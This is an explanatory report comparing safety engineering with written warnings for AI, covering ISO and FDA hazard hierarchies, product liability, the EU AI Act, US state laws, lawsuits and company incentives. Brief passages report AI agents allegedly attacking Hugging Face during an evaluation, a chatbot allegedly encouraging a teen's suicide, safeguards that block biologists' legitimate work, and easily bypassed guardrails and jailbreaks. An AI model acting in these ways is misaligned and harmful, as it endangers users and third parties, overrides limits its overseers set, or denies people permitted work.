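Machine designers work through three steps. They first try to remove the hazard, for instance by placing a blade where no hand can reach it. If some danger remains, they add guards, such as a cover that stops the motor when someone opens it. Finally, they provide instructions and warnings for whatever risk is left.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), an international standard, justifies this order on the grounds that features of the machine itself will probably keep working, while even well-designed guards "may fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions. ISO replaced that edition in 2010, and its draft of the next revision keeps the three-step method.

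Medical device makers follow a similar order under another standard, ISO 14971. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains the order. The table adds voice-cloning software for comparison.

| Step | Medical device | Voice-cloning software |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | A connector that doesn't fit the wrong component | A release without the part that copies new voices |
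| Guard against it | A safety interlock or a low-battery alert | A check of the speaker's recorded consent |
| Inform the user | A caution in the manual, or training | A ban on impersonation in the model card |

The FDA ranks manuals and training last because users have to remember the information or look it up, and people forget their training and may not have the manual at hand. These problems can lead a well-meaning nurse to make a mistake, and they apply just as much to a well-meaning developer who read a model card six months ago.

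Where a warning appears also matters. The FDA counts a warning screen as a protective measure in the device if it appears before the user can proceed, which ranks it one step above a caution in the manual. By that standard, a voice-cloning service that displays its consent rule whenever someone uploads a recording does better than one that mentions the rule only in its terms of service.

Engineers keep the warning even after they build a guard. Unless a design change makes a mistake impossible, the FDA wants the label and training to cover that mistake too.

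The ISO standard bases its order on "experience" and cites no figures for how often people ignore instructions. The FDA asks manufacturers to test whether their instructions work. In the final test of a device, at least 15 people from each distinct group of users try it under realistic conditions. They can consult the manual if they would have it in real life, but nobody tells them to. If they make serious mistakes and the manufacturer responds by rewriting the instructions, it has to provide new test data showing that the revised instructions reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

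A test with 15 people usually finds common mistakes but misses rare ones. If one user in ten makes a certain mistake, the chance that it appears at least once is about 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If one user in a hundred makes it, the chance is about 14%.

An AI developer could test a model card in much the same way, by giving 15 downstream developers an ordinary task and a model with a card, then counting how many stay within the card's stated limits. Boyd's datasheet experiment was similar, but it went only as far as the engineers' plans.

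The FDA also advises manufacturers to judge possible mistakes mainly by how severe the harm would be, because the probability is hard to estimate. That advice suits open-weight models, whose developers can't see how often people misuse them. The 2016 guidance was never binding, and the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) is now the final version.

### Product liability in the United States

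US courts once gave warnings more weight. Many of them rely on the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law written by judges, lawyers and academics at the American Law Institute. The Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it. Under comment j in the 1965 edition, a seller that gave a warning could assume that people would read and obey it, and a product that was safe when used as the warning directed was not defective.

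The 1998 edition reversed this in comment l to section 2. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on whether a warning can cure a dangerous design, describes the two comments as obviously in conflict. Under comment l, a manufacturer that can reasonably adopt a safer design must do so instead of issuing a warning that leaves a significant risk. Warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

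FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case that depended on this change. A prominent label warned against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim and showed an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air. A man saw the label, mounted the tyre anyway, and suffered permanent brain damage when it exploded. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design. In 1998, the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict in the man's favour.

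Comparing manufacturers is useful for AI too. If someone misused a voice-cloning service that relied on users ticking a box, a victim's lawyer could cite Descript's recorded consent statement as evidence that a safer design was practical. Microsoft created similar evidence against its first speech model when it removed a component from a later one, although the two products differed in other ways.

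Some legal scholars reject comment l. They see no benefit in paying large damages to people who ignore a clear warning, and they think the rule undermines personal responsibility. The tyre case is a good example for them because the man who ignored the label was the one who got hurt. Their argument is weak for voice cloning, where a fraudster ignores the warning and a grandparent who never saw the model card loses the money.

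The law also treats prescription drugs differently. Chemists can't redesign most of them to remove the side effects without losing the benefit, so the Restatement gives drug makers broad protection if they properly warn the doctors who prescribe them. A hospital that chooses a diagnostic model resembles the doctor, because it has expertise and can judge whether the product suits its patients. Someone who downloads a face-swapping program does not resemble the doctor, because they have no patient and no professional duty.

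According to In Compliance Magazine, the California Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* imposed liability only for products that were unsafe for their intended use. Courts later extended liability to misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which can include a customer's failure to follow the warnings.

Europe is moving in the same direction. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Under its introductory text, a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe.

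### The same order in the EU's AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out almost the same three steps for high-risk systems. These include AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The company that develops the system must:

1. eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible
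2. where appropriate, add measures to control the risks it can't eliminate
3. give information, and training where appropriate, to the organisations that use the system

The company must also judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. The final version gives companies more room than an earlier draft, which would have required them to reduce risks as far as possible. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" using an older principle, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a company would struggle to justify leaving out a cheap and effective check.

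Article 9 requires companies to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of intended use. Its wording isn't entirely consistent, because the paragraph on adopting measures refers only to risks identified under intended use, while the paragraph on reducing risks through design refers to both. A company could argue that it has to study misuse but not always prevent it, although the study would then have little purpose.

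*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt until their developers significantly change the design.

The amended Act also gives legal effect to one written restriction. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer normally has to help by providing documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. But the developer doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a model card or licence could therefore exempt a developer from helping another company make its product safe.

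### Rules that mainly demand documents

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required their developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, tell downstream developers what the models can and can't do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Digital Omnibus didn't change these duties.

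A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. The Code includes a Model Documentation Form with fields for the model's size, training, intended or prohibited uses and acceptable use policy. The form contains much of the same information as a model card, but developers don't have to publish it. Regulators can request some parts, and downstream developers receive others.

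Open-source developers are exempt from both kinds of technical documentation if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. Publishing a model makes it only partly transparent, although the exemption relies on publication for transparency. Anyone can inspect the weights, but they can't learn from them which safety tests the developer ran or what failed.

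The exemption ends for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, took about 2 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, less than 1/400 of the threshold. A small voice-cloning model could be very useful to fraudsters and still fall far below the threshold.

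California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, developers must publish a transparency report stating its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework for managing it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, a threshold far above the harm from ordinary fraud or harassment.

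Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own framework and can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes a voluntary promise binding, but the company still decides how much to promise. A developer that follows a weak framework may therefore be in a better legal position than one that sometimes breaks a strict framework.

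The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it will require a published framework and reports of safety incidents, but no particular safeguard.

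### Rules that demand safeguards

In the EU, developers of systemic-risk models have to do more than document them. Article 55 requires them to test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter describes how to do this and covers risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI.

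The chapter's examples of mitigations are mostly built-in safeguards: filtered training data, trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and gradual access. Companies that sign it must ensure their mitigations withstand pressure such as jailbreaks and further training meant to remove safeguards. They must also consider how they release the model, so a refusal that works on a company's own servers may not be enough for open weights. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 also binds developers that don't sign, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

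Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, reports that companies should build in safeguards against practices the AI Act bans outright, such as harmful manipulation, and also exclude those uses in their terms. The guidelines therefore treat a contract clause as an addition to built-in safeguards. They aren't binding, and companies need only take measures that are feasible and proportionate.

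The ban on "nudification" is the clearest case of a law that requires safeguards. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell or release such a system in the EU if making this material is its intended purpose. The ban also covers a general-purpose image generator if both of these conditions hold:

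- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and users can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate technical measures and other safeguards to prevent this reliably, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Suppose a company runs an image generator that will undress a person in a photograph on request. If its only protection is a line in its terms of use, it does not comply with the regulation, which calls for technical measures. If it adds trained refusals and a classifier and responds to reports of abuse, it could remain lawful even though a determined user occasionally succeeds. Its measures would have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or make it sufficiently less likely.

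The European Union lists "usage restrictions" among its examples of safeguards, alongside data cleaning, refusal training, content filters and abuse detection. A written rule can therefore contribute to compliance, for instance by giving the company grounds to close an account. But it would be hard to argue that the rule alone "reliably" prevents misuse.

The regulation makes some allowance for open-source releases. When somebody bypasses a safeguard, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, such as publishing a corrected version or withdrawing the old one. It is less clear how easy a safeguard may be to remove. A filter that users can switch off in a settings menu would clearly be inadequate. Retraining a model on thousands of images might count as a significant technical modification, but the regulation doesn't define the term.

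The ban might not apply to volunteers who develop face-swapping software, for a different reason. According to Freshfields, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of commercial activity, and a hobby project may not qualify. A person who uses the software to make the prohibited material may still be breaking other laws.

The ban is also limited to images that realistically expose intimate parts or depict explicit sexual activity. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026 would probably fall outside it, as would a cloned voice asking for bail money. For voice cloning, the AI Act mainly requires developers to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, and systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

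Violators of the nudification ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that removing images afterwards or "being transparent about it, is not nearly enough". The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet have a settled interpretation of "adequate".

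A ban, like a model card, does nothing until somebody enforces it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the EU's ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the law, but the operators evidently didn't shut down voluntarily.

| Rule | Threshold | Main demand | Start |
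|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | Documents | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Safeguards, tests and reports | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Documents | 1 January 2026 |
| EU nudification ban | None | Safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
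| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Documents | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 9 | High-risk systems | Design, then controls, then information | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. All of them would let the government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would demand:

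- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

An approval system would make the quality of safeguards matter more than it does under SB 53, because a regulator could reject a model even if its developer had documented its dangers perfectly.

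### Terms of use as a defence in court

The best-known attempt to use written terms as a defence came in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and that OpenAI had designed it defectively.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused the product and broken its terms, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission and prohibited both use for self-harm and attempts to get around safety measures. It also cited a term telling users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI designed it to work.

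OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. Under the Restatement's approach, this argument deserves more attention than the terms, because it bears on whether the product's safeguards were reasonable. The parents can answer that a safeguard is inadequate if it responds 100 times without ending the conversation or alerting anyone. These are the two sides' arguments, not a court's findings.

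The terms may even hurt OpenAI. Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable, and a company that specifically prohibits a use has thought of it. A model card's list of out-of-scope uses can likewise help a plaintiff prove that the developer foresaw the harm. Microsoft, for example, mentioned ransom calls in its model card before anyone had downloaded the model. It would be bad if developers responded by writing vaguer cards.

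One early ruling suggests that judges may apply product liability to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against Character.AI to continue. A mother had sued the company after her 14-year-old son died. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

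In another Florida case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The company also denies that it had a duty to warn, which here means alerting someone to a dangerous person rather than labelling a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she told the court the company can't use the First Amendment as a shield.

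State governments have instead challenged what OpenAI told the public. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states object, for example, to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and to descriptions of the product as trustworthy. They also allege that users can easily get around some of the guardrails and that OpenAI released models without enough safety testing.

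In these cases, a company's safety documents could be used against it. A warning may help the company show that it informed its users, but a reassuring statement can be deceptive if the safeguards behind it are weak. The company could reduce that risk by improving its safeguards or claiming less about them.

Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight complaints are coordinated, share lawyers and contain long identical passages. The complaints are therefore closer to one set of allegations filed in eight courts than to eight independent investigations. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

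In a suit filed on 16 November 2026, California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A model card could hardly be a defence here, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own evaluation and nobody outside the company had ignored a warning.

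### How far the comparison with machines holds

A machine designer starts by deciding what the machine is for, who will use it and where. The draft revision of ISO 12100 lists these limits before hazards. A developer of a general-purpose model can't set these limits in the same way, because the same model may be used to write a school play and to analyse a contract. Nobody can design out every hazard of every use.

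A developer can act on the misuses it already knows about without a complete list of uses, as OpenAI did with images of public figures in DALL·E 3. Product designers have accounted for foreseeable misuse for decades, including in products with many uses, such as knives and ladders. The nudification ban applies this idea to AI by addressing one specific harm, regardless of what else the system can do.

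When the harm depends on the setting, as with a model that reads X-rays, the developer often has no safer design to choose. Comment l accepts a warning in that situation, and Article 9's measures include informing the organisation that uses the system. Neither excuses a developer for skipping a check it could easily have built, such as an age limit.

Machine safety also deals mostly with accidents. A press operator wants to avoid injury and so has a reason to heed a warning. The FDA separates ordinary mistakes from "abnormal use", meaning deliberate or reckless conduct that no reasonable design of the controls could prevent. A developer could fairly put fraud in that category when an expert spends weeks dismantling a safeguard, but not when someone uploads a stranger's voice and ticks a box.

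The analogy between machine guards and model safeguards is weakest for open-weight models. A factory can remove the guard from a press, and US courts often excuse a manufacturer when someone has substantially altered its product after the sale. But each factory has to remove its own guard, while one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone. A safeguard that few people would bother to remove may therefore be adequate on a machine but protect very little on an open-weight model.

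For open weights, safety engineering's order of steps therefore favours the first step, designing out the hazard, even more strongly. A developer can do this by filtering the training data or withholding a component. If neither makes the remaining risk acceptable, a machine designer would keep the product off the market rather than sell it with a stronger label. The equivalent for an AI developer is to host the model without releasing its weights, or not to release it at all.

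## Why do companies choose documents, safeguards or neither?

A company pays for its safeguards, but much of the benefit goes to people who never buy its products. Documents cost less and leave the rest of the work of preventing harm to users and downstream developers. But a candid document can hurt the company that publishes it, which helps explain why some documents are vague, late or missing.

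### The cost of a safeguard

Liang and colleagues took about 40 minutes to write each model card they added to Hugging Face. A long system card takes far more work, but publishing one doesn't make a model slower, less capable or more annoying to use, the way a safeguard can. Moonshot accepted a score almost ten percentage points lower on its own hacking test to make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer to release, and Anthropic's first classifiers added nearly a quarter to computing costs.

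Here is an example with invented numbers. A voice-cloning service has 100,000 customers who each pay $5 a month, or $6 million a year in total. It could check speakers' recorded consent for $200,000 a year. The check would prevent 300 frauds a year with an average loss of $5,000, but it would also drive some honest customers away.

| | Only this company adds the check | Its rivals add it too |
|---|---|---|
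| Customers who leave | 4% | 1% |
| Lost sales | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of running the check | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost to the company | $440,000 | $260,000 |
| Losses prevented for victims | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Share of those losses the company would have to bear to break even | 29% | 17% |

A company that adds the check alone spends $440,000 to save other people $1.5 million. This benefits society overall, but the company loses money unless lawsuits, fines and bad publicity would otherwise cost it at least 29% of the victims' losses. If its rivals have to add the same check, the break-even point falls to 17%, because annoyed customers have nowhere easier to go. The table's figures also depend on blocked fraudsters giving up. If they switched to a rival, a check at one company would prevent less harm, and acting first would look even less attractive.

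For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, some of whom described commercial pressure. One was reluctant to raise ethics with every customer because the company was already losing many customers and the discussions could become a "bottleneck". Another said the company was so focused on growth that ethical AI was "not really a big concern at this point".

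### Leaving responsibility to the next company

The engineers in these interviews worked at eight companies, in universities and on open-source projects. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought dealing with it was someone else's job.

One of them had built a machine translation demo from open-source components. He didn't take full responsibility for those components because other people had written them, and he didn't think he had to correct biased translations. The people who looked at the demo cared about speed and accuracy, and he expected any engineer who built on it to know about bias already. "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side," he said. A client could just as easily have assumed that he had dealt with the bias.

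Another engineer compared his work to making equipment that produces pipes, which somebody else might turn into gun barrels. The comparison has some force, because the developer of a general-purpose tool can't track every use of it. Engineers closer to the finished product thought they had more control. A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality training for the defence industry said the company would always vet its customers to some extent. Someone from the company had met most of them in person, but the technical lead admitted that this "doesn't scale".

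A model card suits this arrangement because the developer can hand over a warning along with the model. That can be a sensible division of labour if the next company understands the warning and can act on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may not even know about a risk:

- A supplier knows about the risk but keeps it quiet, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality.
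- The supplier doesn't realise that it has created a risk.
- The risk arises only when several suppliers' components interact.

A candid document solves the first problem. It can't solve the other two, because nobody knows about the risk when the document is written.

When harm occurs, each company can plausibly blame another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes the same problem inside organisations. If several teams and managers share responsibility for a system, it may be impossible to identify anyone accountable for the result.

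All of this can happen in good faith. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he believed to be a fact, not making excuses. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that even developers committed to preventing harm left the main responsibility to users. One developer, who worked on healthcare AI, was a partial exception and felt directly responsible for some users' wellbeing. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither can show how common these attitudes are today.

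### Looking responsible

Some of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed thought a reputation for responsible AI would help sell their products. One said that using terms like "ethical" and "responsible" "could only help you" when trying to win a first sale. Another doubted the executives who used such language, because it wasn't always clear that anything was happening.

Documents suit this kind of marketing. A customer can easily see that a company has published a list of forbidden uses, but would need test results to judge its safeguards. This may be one reason all 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index published such a list, while only three published evidence on how well their mitigations worked.

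Concern for reputation can also lead companies to do more than publish a document. One engineer's company cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using the company's software unethically. In the engineer's view, company owners act when the public's opinion of their morals affects the "bottom line". But this motive is weak when the harm never reaches the news, or when nobody can trace it to a particular product, as with most voice-cloning scams.

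### Why candid documents are rare

A company that publishes its failures gives critics and lawyers something to quote. Rodriguez and colleagues call the fear of criticism or liability a major obstacle to transparency within companies, and say that developers of classifiers for child sexual abuse material were reluctant to go first. OpenAI, for example, immediately drew criticism for the racial disparity it disclosed, while rivals had published no figures for critics to cite.

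The people who write the documents have little incentive to do it well. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations typically give documentation a low priority unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. Staff often think product work will do more to get them promoted, and they often don't benefit from the documents they write. When time is short, they copy text from documents about other systems, leave questions blank, or record only what their own team needs.

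Ethical problems are especially likely to go unrecorded. Some staff feel unqualified to predict how others will use a system, and some may want to avoid personal responsibility. Winecoff and Bogen also think staff may fear lawsuits or bad publicity if outsiders see the document, but this is their conjecture, not a finding from the studies they reviewed.

Widder and Nafus's interviews suggest that this work has low status. One engineer had no time in a normal week to think about responsible AI, because nobody had asked for it. Companies often gave the paperwork to contractors. In one case, a woman felt stuck with the administrative "release steps" that nobody else wanted.

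A conscientious author may also lack the power to change anything. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster lists lack of power to act among four common barriers to responsible AI. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study of an organisation whose staff recognised that race is a complicated social category. The organisation still sorted people into fixed, mutually exclusive groups, because business demands largely determined its approach.

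Staff sometimes resist without writing anything down. A client asked an engineer in Widder and Nafus's study and her team to track garment workers' movements. She watched the client's videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried that the software would report anyone who took a break. The team kept giving the project a low priority until the client withdrew. This may have protected the workers, but it would not have warned the next company the client approached.

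### Late, short and missing system cards

Competition gives companies a reason to release a model as soon as it works, even if the safety report isn't finished. In 2025, Google and OpenAI both released models without a safety report.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a model card, claiming that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks. On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no card (Fortune, 2025). Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

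The delay mattered partly because Google and other companies had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reported in August that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust.

Google had described the release as a preview. In a May version of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series becomes generally available. A company that follows this schedule can release a model to the public before it considers the full report due, even though calling the release a preview doesn't change the risks to the people using it.

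OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025 without a system card. AllSides (2025) reported that a spokesperson told TechCrunch it was "not a frontier model", although OpenAI said it outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming. It's reasonable to test a minor update less than a major new model, but OpenAI itself decided which kind GPT-4.1 was, and without a report nobody outside the company could check that judgement. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product.

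These cases fit the theory that competition shortens or delays safety reports, but they don't prove it. Poor planning could also make a report late.

A short report can be as good as a long one. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI published an addendum to an earlier system card instead of a full new one. The addendum included tests that OpenAI had recently added to its standard set, covering users who show signs of delusions or mania and users who become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Repeating the unchanged material would have made the addendum longer but no more informative.

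It can be hard to check afterwards whether a model card was published on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the date of the latest update to each card for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Seven cards, including those for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, have the same date in February 2025, so the list doesn't show when they were first published.

California's SB 53 has since taken part of this decision away from companies. If GPT-4.1 was above the law's computing threshold, OpenAI's answer about it would no longer be enough, because the company would have to publish a transparency report by the time it deployed the model.

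### The resignation of OpenAI's safety report leader

A company can publish a safety report with every launch and still move too fast in the view of the person overseeing those reports. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the company's framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In October 2026, he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI wasn't taking the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

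Robinson objected in particular to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as about the company's culture, not a missing rule.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed a model release over safety concerns, which is some evidence that it holds models back. One delay is also compatible with Robinson's account, because a company may hold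 back one model and still rush others.

Iterative deployment has an advantage for a hosted model, because some misuses become obvious only when many people have access. But the first victims are harmed before the company learns about the misuse, and the approach makes much less sense for open weights.

Robinson wasn't the first senior safety employee to leave with this complaint. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. Such departures are a poor guide to what most staff think, because employees who are satisfied with a company's safety work rarely resign over it. However, Robinson's criticism deserves more weight because he knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI produced its safety reports.

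### Reasons that don't depend on profit

Researchers often need a model with some or all of its safeguards removed. For example, to measure how much a classifier helps, they have to attack the model with the classifier on and again with it off. Outside researchers can do this only if a company gives them special access or publishes the weights.

Developers may also be right that they don't know enough about how people will use their work. Widder and Nafus interviewed a student who was building software to detect cancer. He didn't know what the X-ray machine that produced his images looked like, and he couldn't judge how its settings had affected them. If a developer in that position guessed at a safeguard, it might block the wrong cases, so it would be better to state what is unknown and involve someone who works with the machine.

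Some safeguards also block useful work, as biologists found with Claude Fable 5. A company that expects this can have an honest reason to leave a safeguard out, but it could also try to build a more precise one.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a broader case for open models. It argues that people outside the original company can inspect these models for hidden faults, adapt them to their own fields, and use them without sending private data to the developer. Users had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The commentary also warns that if the most capable models stayed closed, everyone would depend on a few large companies.

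The commentary acknowledges that developers lose control of open models, but argues that other people can still prevent harm. For example, companies that sell fertiliser or synthetic biology services can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. It also argues that, as of August 2025, the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages. By July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

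The arguments for and against open models also serve commercial interests. Companies that sell products built on open models save money when the weights are free. A company that keeps its model closed can both enforce its safeguards and charge for access, so an outsider can't easily tell whether safety or revenue mattered more.

In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal proposes dividing responsibility for harm according to who could have prevented it. Model developers would answer for training, testing and the decision to release. Companies that build products would answer for what the model can access and which actions need human approval. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model made catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking the release would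 meaningfully reduce the danger.

Only Microsoft could decide whether its first VibeVoice release included the part that copies new voices. Under this principle, a fraudster who used that part would still be to blame for the fraud, but Microsoft would be responsible for a choice that nobody downstream could reverse. The essay's test for blocking a release explicitly excludes ordinary fraud and abuse, so Microsoft could have published the model, but it would have had to justify including the voice-copying part.

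### What has moved companies towards engineering

Public failures have led to some of the clearest changes, including Microsoft's omission of a component from its second speech model and xAI's restrictions on Grok. Once the harm was public, the companies could no longer easily rely on a written rule alone.

Customers may leave if a safeguard gets in their way, but their complaints can also lead to a better design, as when Anthropic changed how it stores business customers' conversations.

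Laws can turn a general concern into somebody's job. Nearly half of the engineers in Widder and Nafus's study mentioned privacy laws or similar company or industry rules. Privacy and narrow kinds of bias received more attention than other harms, partly because engineers could treat them as defined tasks. More recently, Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text because it had signed an EU code of practice.

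Regulators can also pressure companies that carry or distribute AI products and their output. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that the US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom, a phone company, $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated Joe Biden. Lingo hadn't made the voice, but it could have stopped the calls. The European Commission took a similar approach when it questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps.

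Some of the legal pressure on companies to build safeguards may not last. In early October 2026, a US appeals court blocked a Minnesota law against "nudified" photos in a lawsuit involving xAI, according to a headline in The Express Tribune. Companies that expect a court to block such a law have less reason to build the safeguards it would require.
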